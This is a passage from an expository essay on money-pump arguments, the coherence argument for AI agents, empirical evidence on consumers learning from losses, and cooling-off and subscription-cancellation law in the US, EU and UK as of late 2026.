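# Consumer protection law and institutions as substitutes for individual coherence

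## Incoherent preferences and the argument from exploitation

Consumer protection law governs how sellers may treat buyers, including what they must disclose, which contracts a buyer may cancel and when they owe her a refund. Together with related arrangements, such as financial advisers' duties to their clients and customer ratings of shops, it protects people from bargains that harm them. Decision theory, the study of how an agent ought to choose, offers a different protection. An agent can make her preferences coherent, which means ordering them so that nobody can lead her through a series of individually acceptable trades that leaves her worse off. Most people's preferences are not fully coherent, yet few people lose their savings because of it. Perhaps institutions provide some of the protection that would otherwise have to come from coherence. This possibility matters beyond consumer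 law. According to a well-known argument about artificial intelligence, the threat of exploitation will make capable AI systems coherent, and AI systems have begun to shop and pay within the same institutions as everybody else.

More exactly, an agent's preferences are coherent when they fit together well enough for an observer to describe her as maximising expected utility. The observer gives every outcome a number, its utility, which stands for how much the agent wants it, and weights each number by how probable she thinks the outcome is. A coin toss that pays £10 on heads and costs £4 on tails is worth £3 on average (half of £10, less half of £4); expected utility is the same sum with wants in place of pounds. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved in the 1940s that such a description exists exactly when the preferences meet four conditions:

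- Completeness: faced with any two options, the agent prefers one or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if she likes X at least as much as Y, and Y at least as much as Z, she likes X at least as much as Z.
- Independence: if she prefers X to Y, she also prefers a gamble that might yield X to an otherwise identical gamble that might yield Y.
- Continuity: roughly, no outcome is so bad that even the tiniest chance of it outweighs a real improvement.

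Coherence does not require a person to want any particular thing. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the risks of advanced AI, illustrates this with pizza in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, an essay on Arbital, a website of technical explanations. Three toppings can be strictly ranked in six ways, and a person with any of these rankings is coherent. Coherence does require an agent to keep to its plans over time unless it learns something new.

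### Two ways to lose money

Suppose Ann owns A. She prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, in each case by more than £1. A trader offers her C in exchange for A and £1, and she accepts because she prefers C. For the same reason, she then pays £1 to swap C for B, and another £1 to swap B for A. She now has A again and £3 less. If she started with £100, she would have £1 left after thirty-three rounds. Philosophers call this a money pump, a series of trades, each acceptable to the agent, that leaves her with a sure loss because of the structure of her preferences. No utilities could represent Ann's preferences, because A's utility would have to be higher than B's, B's higher than C's, and C's higher than A's.

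A cycle like Ann's can arise from preferences that each seem reasonable. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), the philosopher Johan Gustafsson describes a coffee drinker who cannot taste the difference that a single lump of sugar makes. Between one lump and two she takes one, to keep her sugar down, and between two and three she takes two. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she has a sweet tooth, so she takes three. Gustafsson's example of exploitation is an academic with three job offers, each a little more prestigious and a little worse paid than the next. She prefers the more prestigious offer when the difference in pay is small, but she prefers the best-paid offer to the worst-paid one. A dean charges her $20 for each switch to an offer she prefers, and after three switches she holds her original offer again and has lost $60.

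The trader does not have to deceive anyone. In *A Deluxe Money Pump* (Dougherty 2014), an ice-cream seller leads a customer repeatedly around her cycle of preferences while telling her exactly what he is doing. A money pump also does not require a cycle of preferences among goods as concrete as job contracts. Most people prefer $1 million for certain to a 90% chance of $5 million, but most also prefer a 9% chance of $5 million to a 10% chance of $1 million. Together, these preferences violate the independence axiom. Yudkowsky builds a money pump from them in Arbital's *Sufficiently optimized agents appear coherent*. A switch determines which of the two long shots the victim gets. It starts at the 10% chance of $1 million, and he pays a cent to move it to the 9% chance of $5 million. Two ten-sided dice determine the result. If the first die keeps him in the game, he now faces a choice between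 $1 million for certain and a 90% chance of $5 million, so he pays another cent to move the switch back. Whatever the dice show, he would have been at least a cent better off if he had left the switch alone.

That trick works once for each roll of the dice, whereas the trader can exploit Ann again as soon as she is back at A. The online essay *Money pumping* calls the first sort of pump "weak" and the second "strong". The difference affects how much an institution has to do, because a weak pump costs the victim little unless someone keeps setting it up.

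Ordinary consumers are more likely to suffer a loss that involves no cycle. Suppose Ben sees a streaming service that is free for the first month and £10 a month thereafter. The free month is worth £8 to him, and later months are worth nothing. Cancelling requires a phone call so tedious that, on the day, he would pay £12 to avoid it. Ben counts anything that falls in a later month at half its value, so when he signs up, the call counts as £6 against £8 of viewing. He takes the trial, intending to ring before the first charge because delay would only add to the bill. When the day comes, the call counts at its full £12. Putting it off for a month would count as £11, made up of £6 for the call and £5 for the extra charge. He puts it off, certain that he will ring next month, but then the same calculation leads him to delay again. After six charges, a bank statement shocks him into ringing.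 By then he has paid £60 for months of service that were worth nothing to him.

Economists call a consumer like Ben naive, meaning that he mispredicts his later behaviour. A sophisticated consumer has the same bias toward the present but foresees its effects and plans around them, for example by declining the trial or paying with a card that expires within the month.

Sophistication would also save Ann from the trader described above, but not if he rearranged his offers. If she knows the whole original sequence in advance, she can reason backwards from the end. She would accept A at the third step, so accepting B at the second would leave her with A and £3 less. She prefers to stop at C, £1 down, and has no complaint, since she wanted C more than A by over £1. But the trader could instead start by asking Ann, who holds A, for £1 to go away. If she refuses, he will offer her B, and if she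 refuses that, he will offer her C. Ann knows that she would take C at the last step, so the middle step is a choice between B and C, and she would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and A less £1. She prefers A less £1, so she pays to keep what she already had. This is a version of what *Money-Pump Arguments* calls the upfront pump.

Gustafsson insists that in a proper money pump the exploiter knows nothing that the victim doesn't, because losing to someone better informed need not show anything wrong with one's preferences. By that standard, Ben's loss of £60 is not a clear example of a money pump. His reversal over time is a real inconsistency, but the loss also depended on his wrongly predicting when he would ring, and a company with records of thousands of trial users may well know that better than he does.

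### From exploitation to coherent machines

If incoherence costs money, somebody has a reason to get rid of it. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2008) applies this reasoning to AI and argues that sufficiently advanced systems of any design will tend to represent their goals as utility functions. In a talk on the paper, *AGI-08 Talk*, Omohundro (2009) said that adversaries have an incentive to find an agent's inconsistencies and take money from it, so markets push agents toward consistency, much as natural selection pushes species. He added that markets and evolution press only on weaknesses that some competitor is exploiting now, a limit that bears directly on consumer protection. He thought a machine able to rewrite itself would go further and remove every weakness it could find, provided the repair was not too expensive.

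Yudkowsky's version of the argument does not require the agent to rewrite itself. Someone who prefers San Francisco to Berkeley, San Jose to San Francisco and Berkeley to San Jose will spend $150 on three taxis and finish where she began. The agent might notice the waste, or, according to Arbital, its programmers might notice that they would rather it did not spend money in circles. Somebody only has to see a particular loss and have the means to stop it, without objecting to incoherence as such. For an AI system, that may be the company that trained it.

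The philosopher Adam Bales has reconstructed the argument so that each step is open to inspection. It has three premises.

1. An agent who breaks any of the four conditions can be led through a series of trades to a sure loss.
2. Advanced AI systems will not be open to losses of that kind.
3. Knowing that a system acts as if it maximised expected utility helps people predict what it will do.

The first two premises, combined with von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, imply that advanced AI will act as if it maximised expected utility. The third premise makes this conclusion useful. Bales thinks all three premises are false as stated but that each contains something worth keeping.

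The first premise fails for the continuity condition. An agent who violates it may pay a penny to remove a one-in-ten risk of some dreaded outcome, a penny to remove a one-in-a-million risk, and so on without end. That may be odd, but it is not a sure loss. The third premise fails because expected utility fits any behaviour if there is no limit on what an agent may value. Someone who pays a penny each time to go from apple to banana to carrot and back to apple might simply value a banana at noon, a carrot at one o'clock and an apple at two. The model is therefore informative only if we already know something about what the agent wants.

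Elliott Thornley, also a philosopher, attacks a different part of the first premise. Writers on AI often cite "coherence theorems", which are supposed to show that any agent who does not maximise expected utility is liable to choose something worse by her own standards. Thornley denies that any such theorem exists. The von Neumann–Morgenstern result links four conditions to a mathematical description, and losses are not part of it. Connecting the conditions to losses takes further argument, which he thinks fails for completeness. A person may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a lost wedding album, and still have none when someone adds a dollar to the egg. This shows that she has a gap in her preferences, since if she had been indifferent the dollar would have decided the matter. She can avoid every pump aimed at the gap by never choosing anything she likes less than an option she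 has already turned down. A critic replied with a short proof that an agent cannot have cyclic preferences if she has a definite price for every switch and nobody can pump her. He called this a coherence theorem, and said that readers should expect an English summary of a theorem to leave out some of its assumptions. Thornley accepted the proof but not the label, because the proof rules out cycles without establishing expected utility. The two ended up agreeing on nearly everything except how serious the original error had been. On either view, Ann's cyclic preferences leave her open to exploitation.

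Bales's objections to the second premise matter most for institutions, because they concern whether avoiding exploitation is worth the trouble. Bales argues that hypothetical exploitation does no harm. An inconsistency hurts an agent only if some other party knows of it, wants to exploit it and can. An AI system with cyclic preferences about a rare mineral is safe from anyone who has none of the mineral to trade. Bales also argues that becoming consistent has drawbacks. The effort could instead go into understanding financial markets, for example, where ignorance might lose the agent far more. Exact expected-utility reasoning over a detailed picture of the world is beyond any feasible computation, so every real agent approximates. An AI system that designs its successor may also not want to make the successor's preferences consistent. Suppose the system prefers A to B, B to C and C to A,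 and builds a successor that prefers A to C instead. The successor will pay to exchange C for A, which the first system considers a change for the worse.

Some agents have done well without consistent preferences. Suppose a company's board has three members and decides by majority. Alice ranks the options Z, X, Y; Bob ranks them X, Y, Z; and Carol ranks them Y, Z, X. Each member is consistent, but Alice and Bob outvote Carol for X over Y, Bob and Carol outvote Alice for Y over Z, and Carol and Alice outvote Bob for Z over X. The board's preferences therefore form a cycle, like Ann's. Boards still decide by majority, even though commercial competition ought to punish weakness, and Bales infers that either the cycle rarely does much harm or voting brings benefits that outweigh it. But the law may also be part of the explanation. It binds a company's directors to act in its interest and lets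 the company recover money from people who cheat it, which makes it hard to run a money pump on a company and keep the proceeds.

Bales keeps a weaker claim, that the prospect of exploitation pushes AI systems toward coherence, more so in situations they are likely to meet, and most of all where exploitation is a serious risk. *Agency*, a summary page from AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, similarly describes a probable pressure toward coherence in agents that have preferences. Yudkowsky had himself allowed that a harmless inconsistency might survive because removing it would not be worth even a little computing power.

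Coherence pressure is the gain that whoever can change an agent expects from removing an exploitable inconsistency in it, so its size can be estimated. If Ben has a one in ten chance each year of falling into a £60 trap, a cure is worth £6 a year to him, and he will not pay £200 a year for a course in self-control. The pressure is zero if nobody sets such traps, and close to zero for Ben if somebody always reimburses him, though perhaps not for whoever pays.

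### Lies and other ways to take advantage

So far, this section has used "exploitation" in a narrow sense, to mean gaining from the structure of someone's preferences. In ordinary speech the word covers any way of taking advantage of someone, and Bales points out that most of what people complain of under that name works by other means. Fraudsters supply false information, employers who underpay rely on economic power, and skilled investors profit because they understand the market better than the people they trade with. Coherence gives no protection against most exploitation in this wide sense.

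Suppose a perfectly coherent buyer values a gold watch at £500 and a gilded one at £20. A seller who seems honest tells her that a watch is gold. She thinks there is a 95% chance he is telling the truth, so the watch is worth £476 to her on average, and she pays £300 for it. The watch turns out to be gilded, so she has lost £280. Rearranging her preferences would not have prevented this, but a jeweller's inspection or a law against lying could have.

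The reverse also holds, since a law against lying would not have saved Ann. Her trader told no lies, and Dougherty's ice-cream seller explained himself in full. Such a law substitutes for coherence only when a seller lies to exploit an inconsistency, as when a company assures Ben that he can cancel with one click and then makes him telephone. To stop a company from exploiting the same inconsistency honestly, a legislature would have to regulate the contract itself, for instance by requiring a cancel button. Anyone who credits consumer law with keeping incoherent people solvent therefore has to ask which of their losses came from inconsistency.

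### Why few people are pumped

There is little doubt that most people are inconsistent. Arbital describes preference reversals as a common finding in behavioural psychology that experimenters can reliably produce in the laboratory. Why, then, do we never meet anyone like Ann?

Perhaps nobody offers her the trades. To exploit someone's cyclic preferences, a trader must know that particular person's cycle (the dean had heard rumours about his victim's tastes) and have the goods to take her round it, and would gain only a few pounds each time. This seems right for cyclic preferences but is much less convincing for Ben, whose weakness is so widespread that a company can profit from it with a standard contract, without knowing anything about him in particular.

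In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), the philosopher Nick Beckstead gives an explanation for the missing offers that he finds more plausible. He suggests that people do not act on their preferences as rigidly as the argument assumes. When they see that their preferences are about to cost them money for nothing, they change the preferences or stop acting on some of them, so he thinks money pumps pose no practical danger to human beings. Experimenters have tested this idea by exploiting people and watching whether their choices become consistent. His explanation fits Ann well, since she would almost certainly notice by the third circuit that she was holding A again. But it depends on the victim seeing the loss, and Ben's is spread over six monthly instalments on card statements he may not read.

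The remaining explanation is that protective institutions limit the losses. These are laws, duties, market rules and record-keeping systems that prevent, reverse or reassign losses from exploitation. A cooling-off period gives a buyer some days to undo a purchase. An adviser with a duty of loyalty may not sell his client a circle of pointless swaps. Competition between sellers may do some of this without any law, and there is a theorem in which it prevents sure losses. Institutions cannot prevent or remedy every loss. Omohundro's first example of a circular preference was a person who wears herself out driving from city to city, with no adversary she could sue.

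The three explanations can each be true of different losses, but they imply different results when protection changes. If nobody is offering the trades, repealing a cancellation right should make no difference. If people learn, losses should rise after the repeal and then fall back as the victims learn to avoid them. If the institution was preventing the losses, they should rise and stay up, and where it remains in force people should go on being inconsistent while losing little.

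In the last case, the loss may have disappeared or moved to someone else. A rule that makes Ben's subscription lapse unless he renews it removes the loss, because he keeps his £60 and the company never gets it. A rule that makes his bank refund him while the company keeps the money only moves the loss to the bank. Ben then has little reason to change his habits, but the bank has a £60 incentive to change them or to make it harder for the company to charge his card.

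## How losses push people toward consistency

Exploitation makes people more consistent only if several things happen in order. A person has to meet someone who could profit from her inconsistency. The attempt to exploit her has to succeed and cause a loss, and the loss has to fall on someone who can do something about it and then does. All of this happened with Ben's free trial, ending when he saw his bank statement and rang to cancel. If his email provider had treated the offer as spam, or the company had let unused trials lapse, he would have lost no money and would still be as prone to delay as before.

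Losses can lead to more consistency in three ways. The victim may learn, as when Ann notices that she is holding A again and stops trading. Or the victim may run out of money, which makes the market more consistent although nobody in it has learnt anything. If a hundred people like Ann trade alongside a hundred consistent people, then after thirty-three rounds the consistent people and whoever runs the money pump will have nearly all the money, and hardly anyone will have reason to cater to Ann's tastes. Or somebody else may change the victim or her surroundings. For example, a daughter may take over her father's bank card, or a company may retrain an AI system that keeps buying the same thing twice. Victims have to notice a loss to learn from it, but they can run out of money without noticing. Whether somebody else steps in depends on whether the loss matters to a person who could make the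 change.

### A formula for the pressure

Ben's one in ten chance of losing £60 made a cure worth £6 a year to him. Splitting that chance into two parts, and adding a term for who pays, gives a simple model of coherence pressure. It is an illustration with invented numbers, not a result from the literature:

Yearly pressure = n × q × L × b

Here n is how many times a year the person meets an offer that could exploit a particular inconsistency, q is the chance that such an offer succeeds, and L is the loss each time it does. The last factor, b, is the bearing share, the fraction of the loss that falls on whoever can change. Correcting the inconsistency is worthwhile when the pressure is greater than c, the yearly burden of correcting it in time, attention and annoyance.

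Suppose Maya meets 50 such offers a year, falls for 2% of them (q = 0.02) and loses £80 each time. She bears the whole loss, so the pressure on her is 50 × 0.02 × £80 × 1, or £80 a year. Reading the terms of every offer would prevent these losses and take £30 worth of her time, so she reads them. If her bank starts refunding 80% of such losses, her share of the loss falls to 0.2 and the pressure falls to £16, so she stops reading. If a law on clear pricing instead halves q to 0.01, the pressure is £40 and she keeps reading.

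Because the factors multiply, only their product matters to Maya. She stops correcting once any one of them falls below 37.5% of its original value, since £30 is 37.5% of £80. Mild protections can also be enough in combination. Halving q or refunding 50% would each leave £40 of pressure, but doing both leaves £20, so she stops reading.

Protective institutions differ in which factor they change.

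| Factor | What lowers it |
|---|---|
| n, the number of encounters | Fraud law that deters dishonest sellers; ratings that steer buyers away from them; a duty that forbids an adviser to make the offer |
| q, the chance of success | Rules on clear prices and easy cancellation |
| L, the loss each time | Cooling-off periods; competition that limits what a seller can overcharge |
| b, the bearing share | Refunds paid by a bank or an insurer |

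A refund lowers L if it comes from the exploiter, who then gives back his gain, and lowers b if it comes from anyone else. The source of the refund matters a lot to everyone except Maya. When her bank refunds 80% of her losses, she saves £30 of reading time and bears £16 of losses, so she is £14 better off. But sellers now take £80 a year from her, and the bank pays £64 of it. Before the refund, the total cost of her inconsistency to everyone was the £30 of time she spent reading.

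In the model, Maya knows her own numbers, but real people may underestimate q or never notice L. Her care is also all or nothing, whereas other economic models let consumers choose how careful to be. Still, experimenters can test the model's prediction that people become consistent when somebody exploits them often and they bear the whole loss.

### Exploiting people in the laboratory

Experimenters have done this mostly with an inconsistency called preference reversal. Suppose Dana can have either a 90% chance of £10 or a 30% chance of £30. Both are worth £9 on average. Researchers call the first the P-bet, for its high probability, and the second the $-bet, for its large prize. Like many people, Dana chooses the P-bet when she has to pick one, but puts a higher price on the $-bet, say £12 compared with £8 for the P-bet.

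If she will buy and sell at those prices, an experimenter can sell her the $-bet for £12, let her swap it for the P-bet, which she prefers, and buy the P-bet from her for £8. She then has no bet and £4 less than she started with. If her prices and choices stay the same, he can do it again.

Economists call this sort of trade arbitrage, and Berg, Dickhaut and O'Brien (1985) applied it to preference reversals in *Preference reversal and arbitrage*. Chu and Chu (1990) reported in *The Subsidence of Preference Reversals in Simplified and Marketlike Experimental Settings* that the reversals subside in conditions more like a market. In many experiments with repeated markets, with and without arbitrage, reversals have likewise become rarer or less systematic as people gained experience.

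This fits the formula, but the laboratory is close to the most favourable case. The experimenter hears Dana's prices, watches her choose, and can offer her every trade in the right order, so n and q are both very high.

It is also unclear what the victims learn. Dana could stop the losses by lowering her price for the $-bet to £8, without changing which bet she chooses. She might do so because she has thought harder about what the bet is worth to her, or because she has noticed that naming high prices costs her money. If she lowered the price only to £8.10, she would still be reversing her preferences, but each round would cost her 10p instead of £4. An experimenter who counted only reversals would miss this improvement. The size of the losses matters more than the number of reversals in explaining why people are not drained of their money.

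People can also become more consistent without being exploited. In repeated auctions where the highest bidder pays the second-highest bid, people's bids contradicted their choices in the first round but mostly agreed with them by the fifth, although nobody was exploiting the inconsistency. Such contradictions have also disappeared when people watched the gambles being played out before they chose. Some of the improvement that seems to come from losses may therefore come from information, which an institution could provide without letting anyone lose anything.

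Becoming consistent about bets may or may not make Dana consistent about other things. This matters a great deal because no trader will ever exploit her over everything she cares about. *Rationality spillovers* (Cherry, Crocker and Shogren, 2001) named the transfer of consistency from a setting that punishes inconsistency to one that does not. If spillovers are strong, a few exploiters could make a person consistent throughout her economic life. If they are weak, each inconsistency will last until somebody finds it profitable to exploit it.

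### Learning from card fees, and forgetting

Outside the laboratory, the best records of people responding to small repeated losses come from credit cards. A late-payment fee is closer to Ben's trouble than to a money pump, because the customer meant to pay on time and forgot, which involves no cycle of preferences. But she bears the whole fee and sees it on her statement, so she has a reason and an opportunity to learn.

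*Learning in the Credit Card Market* (Agarwal, Driscoll and colleagues, 2013) followed about 128,000 accounts at a large American bank from January 2002 to December 2004. Holders of new cards paid about $14 a month in fees for paying late, exceeding their credit limit or withdrawing cash. These payments fell by about 75% over the first four years of an account. In a typical month, about 27% of new accounts incurred a late fee, compared with 19% after a year and 7% after four years.

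Someone who had paid a late fee last month was 40% less likely than average to pay one this month, and was especially likely to send her next payment more than two weeks early. But a year after a fee, the effect had almost vanished. Agarwal and his co-authors estimate that each month people lose 10% to 20% of what they learned from a fee, which would leave between 7% and 28% of it after twelve months. Customers with higher incomes learned more than twice as fast as those with lower incomes, and forgot more slowly.

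The formula adds up losses over a year regardless of when they happen, so it leaves out the effect of forgetting. Eight losses of £10 create the same yearly pressure as one loss of £80, but they give eight reminders. If Maya did not read the terms, she would be caught once a year on average, and she might have forgotten most of the lesson by the next time. An institution that makes exploitation rare without ending it may therefore leave people less practised at avoiding it.

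The researchers could see what people paid but not what they knew or remembered, and they call their findings "suggestive correlations". Later British data cast doubt on whether people were "learning". Gathergood, Sakaguchi and colleagues (2019), in *How Do Consumers Avoid Penalty Fees?*, examined about 243,000 cards opened with five companies in 2013 and 2014. Late fees again fell steeply over the first few months, but the whole decline came from people who set up automatic payments after missing a due date. Those who kept paying by hand were as likely to pay a late fee as before, at about 20% a month.

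The fee was £12, so a person who stayed with manual payment could expect to lose 12 × 0.2 × £12, or about £29 a year, before counting the higher interest rates that can follow a late payment. Automatic payment was free on every card, and these customers were not short of money, since they had less debt than the people who automated. According to the formula, they should have switched unless they found it very tedious to set up the payment. More likely, they didn't switch because they did not add up the fees. The formula gives the value of a correction, but people may go years without making it.

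Gathergood and colleagues first concluded that consumers do not learn to avoid late fees. Their referees objected that setting up an automatic payment is itself a way of learning, and the published paper leaves the question open. Both descriptions are fair, but they have different implications for coherence. A customer who automates has learnt that she forgets, which makes her sophisticated in the economists' sense, but her memory is no better. She relies on a banking service instead, and if the bank withdrew it she would presumably start paying fees again. Automatic payment can also cause a new loss, since people who automate only the minimum payment may stop paying more than that and so owe more interest.

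### How large real inconsistencies are

Economists can look for inconsistency in ordinary shopping without running an experiment. If a shopper buys one basket when she could have bought another for the same money or less, they say she has revealed a preference for the one she bought. Suppose apples cost £1 and bananas £2 in March, and Erin buys one apple and two bananas for £5. In April the prices are swapped, and she buys two apples and one banana, again for £5. In each month, the other month's basket would have cost only £4. She has therefore revealed a preference for each basket over the other, and no fixed utility function can account for both purchases.

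A trader who could buy at either month's prices could get each basket for £4 and sell it to Erin for £5 in the month when she wanted it. He would make £2, or 20% of the £10 she spent. Echenique, Lee and Shum, in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, call this percentage the money pump index. They calculated it for the food purchases of 494 households in an American city between June 1991 and June 1993, and found that 396 were inconsistent at least once. The inconsistencies were mostly small, with an index of about 6%, which comes to $12.80 for a household with the average monthly food bill of $213. Poorer, older and less educated households had larger inconsistencies.

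Some of the inconsistency may have come from errors in the price data. The researchers knew the shelf prices but not every coupon a household could have used, and errors of that size could account for all the violations they found. Their test is lenient by design, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, it rejected consistency in only about 5% of cases.

More importantly, no household lost $12.80 to anyone. The trader is, in the words of Echenique and colleagues, "a fictional character". *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) treats the amount that a trader could pump from a consumer as a useful measure of how far she departs from maximising utility, not as a forecast of her losses. The index estimates L in the formula, but no trader exploited these households, so n was zero and they faced no pressure to become consistent. They could stay inconsistent for two years without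 losing money or needing a law to protect them.

Supermarket data also help test whether consistency carries over from one part of life to another. *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared two years of meat and vegetable purchases by 1,055 shoppers in southern China with the same people's choices in an experiment. Each person divided 100 tokens between two accounts, only one of which would pay out, and did this 22 times at different exchange rates. The researchers scored both sets of choices on a scale where 1 means perfectly consistent and 0.95 means consistent if one ignores missed savings of up to 5%.

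The average score was 0.946 in the supermarket and 0.941 in the experiment, but people who scored high in one were no more likely than others to score high in the other. Scores on different experimental tasks were somewhat related. In a further group of 302 shoppers, consistency in choices about risk had a correlation of 0.41 with consistency in choices about sharing money with a stranger, where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relation. Within the supermarket, consistency over one pair of years had a correlation of less than 0.2 with consistency over another. Consistency thus seems more like a collection of habits than a general trait. The study did not test whether exploiting people in one setting made them more consistent in another, so it does not contradict Cherry and colleagues. But if losses in one market made people consistent everywhere, one would expect the scores to be more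 closely related.

### Consistency and wealth

Perhaps the losses from inconsistency are too scattered to show up in any single market but add up over a lifetime. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2013), Choi, Kariv and colleagues gave 1,182 Dutch adults 25 choices about how to divide points between two accounts that were equally likely to pay. The average consistency score was 0.881. In the main analysis, which covered 517 households, those whose financial manager scored one standard deviation higher had about 18% more wealth. Other versions of the calculation gave between 15% and 19%. These estimates control for income, education, occupation and family, and adding several years of past income hardly changed the result.

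Choi and colleagues interpret the score as a sign of a general decision-making ability that helps people build wealth. That is plausible, but the correlation would also appear if wealth made people more consistent, for example by giving them practice with investments. Or a third quality, such as patience with numbers, might produce both high scores and large savings. Controlling for income and education makes some of these explanations less likely but doesn't rule them out. The results from China are also puzzling, because a general ability should affect supermarket purchases too. Dividing points between accounts may be much more like managing savings than like buying vegetables.

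If consistency does make people richer, it may do so for reasons other than protecting them from exploitation. A person can lose a lot of money without anyone exploiting her, for example by leaving her savings in an account that pays no interest, or by selling shares in a panic and buying them back at a higher price. A high consistency score also doesn't prove that someone chooses sensibly. Someone who put every point into the same account each time would be perfectly consistent, even though in many rounds the other account would have given her more money at the same odds.

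The Dutch figures also don't measure how much institutions matter, because every household in the study lived under the same consumer law. The study therefore cannot show whether inconsistent people would have fallen further behind with less protection.

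## Cooling-off periods and cancellation rights

The most direct legal remedy for an inconsistent choice is to let the buyer choose again. A cooling-off period, which lawyers call a right of withdrawal, lets the buyer cancel a contract within a few days of making it, without giving a reason. This lowers L, the size of the loss, in the formula for coherence pressure.

Suppose a salesman comes to Farah's home in Chicago and she agrees to pay $500 for a portable air conditioner. The Cooling-Off Rule, which the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, issued in 1972, covers doorstep sales like this. The salesman must tell Farah aloud that she can cancel. He must also give her a copy of the contract, with the same information in bold type near her signature, and two copies of a cancellation form with the deadline filled in. According to the government's online text,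 eCFR's *§ 429.1 The Rule*, she has until midnight on the third business day to mail back one of the forms or send a telegram. If she cancels, the seller has ten business days to return her money and anything she traded in. She must let him collect the machine in much the same condition as it arrived, but if he doesn't come within 20 days, she can keep it. He also can't sell her debt to a finance company until five business days have passed, so that she doesn't cancel and then find she owes the money to someone else.

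A second decision three days later is useful only if something about Farah has changed. In *Projection Bias in Predicting Future Utility* (2003), the economists George Loewenstein, Ted O'Donoghue and Matthew Rabin propose that people know which way their tastes will change but underestimate how much. A hungry shopper knows that she will be less hungry tomorrow, yet she fills her trolley as if she would still be fairly hungry. In its simplest form, this projection bias means that

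Predicted value = (1 − α) × actual value + α × value if her present state lasted

where α is 0 for someone who predicts perfectly and 1 for someone who assumes she will always feel as she does now.

Over a run of ordinary summers, the air conditioner would be worth $300 to Farah. If every summer day were as hot as today, it would be worth $900. With an α of 0.5, she predicts a value of $600, so she buys it for $500. Three days later the weather is mild. If every summer day were like this, the machine would be worth only $100, and she now predicts a value of $200. She cancels and avoids a $200 loss, the difference between the price and the $300 the machine would actually be worth to her.

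Without the right to cancel, a trader could profit from Farah every summer by selling her the machine for $500 in the heat and buying it back for $250 when the weather cooled. The right lets her return it for a full refund, so he makes no profit. But if the heatwave lasts a week, the deadline to cancel will pass while she still thinks the machine is worth $600.

Her second decision isn't especially accurate either. She overestimates the machine's value by $300 on the hot day and underestimates it by $100 on the mild day. If the price had been $250, she would have cancelled a purchase that was good for her. A buyer with a cooling-off period keeps only what seems worth the price in both states, so she will make fewer bad purchases but also miss a few good ones.

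People do seem to make Farah's mistake, though the best-known field evidence shows a small effect. In *Projection Bias in Catalog Orders* (2007), Conlin, O'Donoghue and Vogelsang studied mail orders for cold-weather clothing and equipment. They estimated that buyers were about 4% more likely to return an item if the temperature was 30°F lower on the day they ordered it. The increase is relative, so a return rate of 15% would become 15.6%. Most people presumably return coats for other reasons, such as size.

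### The law in late 2026

The American rule covers only sales of $25 or more in the buyer's home and $130 or more at temporary premises, not purchases in shops or online. In a review of the rule, the FTC (1995) confirmed that it applies to people who sell training courses from rented hotel rooms. Certain sellers of cars and of arts and crafts at temporary sites are exempt.

The European Union gives buyers a much broader right. Under its 2011 Consumer Rights Directive, anyone who buys online, by phone or on the doorstep generally has 14 days to withdraw. For goods, the period starts on delivery, so the buyer can inspect them before deciding. If the seller doesn't tell her about the right, she may have up to 12 months longer. Since 19 June 2026, a 2023 amendment has also required businesses that make contracts through a website or app to provide an online withdrawal function. The buyer clicks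 a clearly labelled button, available throughout the withdrawal period, and confirms her request, and the seller must then acknowledge receiving it. This makes it easier to withdraw during the 14 days but creates no new right to cancel a subscription afterwards.

Someone may be happy with a subscription for the first two weeks and regret it a year later. The UK's Digital Markets, Competition and Consumers Act 2024 therefore provides two 14-day cancellation periods, one starting when the contract begins and the other when a trial, or a contract of a year or more, renews automatically. According to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New UK Subscription Contracts Regime Ready To Go On 1 January 2027* (2026), businesses will also have to send reminders before any free period ends and roughly every six months for weekly or monthly subscriptions. They must also let customers who signed up online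 cancel online.

None of this has taken effect yet. Retail Gazette's *Retailers warned to fast-track subscription changes after new January deadline* (2026) reports that the government postponed the start several times before bringing it forward from spring 2027 to 1 January 2027. The government laid the rules, *The Consumer Subscription Contracts (Cancellation and Information) Regulations 2026* (2026), before Parliament in draft on 19 October, and both Houses have to approve them. They will apply only to new contracts. *Unsubscribe From Confusion?* (2026), by the law firm Lewis Silkin, points out that an older subscription will not come under them merely by renewing. Ben would therefore have no new rights over a streaming service he joined in 2026.

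In the United States, the FTC adopted a "click-to-cancel" rule in 2024 to make leaving a subscription as easy as joining it. A federal appeals court struck the rule down on 8 July 2025, shortly before it was due to take effect, because the FTC had omitted a required preliminary analysis, according to McDermott's *FTC seeks public input on revamp of Negative Option Rule*. The decision revived the original 1973 rule. That rule covers only "prenotification plans", such as a book club that announces each month's book and sends it unless the member declines, according to Kelley Drye's *FTC Relaunches Negative Option Rulemaking with New Questions, New Branding*. The FTC began again in March 2026 by asking for public comments. It offered no draft text and asked, among other questions, whether a new rule was necessary, according to Regulatory Oversight's *FTC Revives Negative Option Rulemaking* (2026).

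American subscribers still have some protection. A 2010 federal statute requires online sellers to provide a simple way to stop recurring charges, and the FTC relied on it in a case against Amazon, which settled for $2.5 billion in September 2025. Some places have gone further, including New York City, whose own click-to-cancel rule took effect on 1 October 2026 (Hanford-Ostmann and Barrett, 2026, *NYC's click-to-cancel rule takes effect Oct. 1*).

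### Noticing, remembering and acting

A right to cancel helps only buyers who know they have it, remember it before the deadline and take the trouble to use it. Suppose 60% of buyers who regret a purchase know about the right, 60% of those remember it in time, and 60% of those use it. Then only about 22% will cancel (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), and the rest will lose as much as they would have without the right.

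In *Written Notice of Cooling-Off Periods* (2014), the law professor Jeff Sovern surveyed American businesses that had to offer cooling-off periods and found that cancellations were rare. He concludes that written notices had given consumers largely illusory protection for forty years. Telling buyers aloud seemed to work somewhat better. Low cancellation numbers alone don't prove that the right is failing, because most buyers may have been satisfied, and some pushy sellers may have behaved better because they knew that customers could cancel. The difference between spoken and written notices is more informative. How buyers learn about the right shouldn't affect how often they regret a purchase, so if more of them cancel after a spoken notice, some buyers who weren't told aloud probably didn't know that they could. However, Sovern relied on sellers' accounts, and sellers who take care to explain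 the right may differ from others in other ways.

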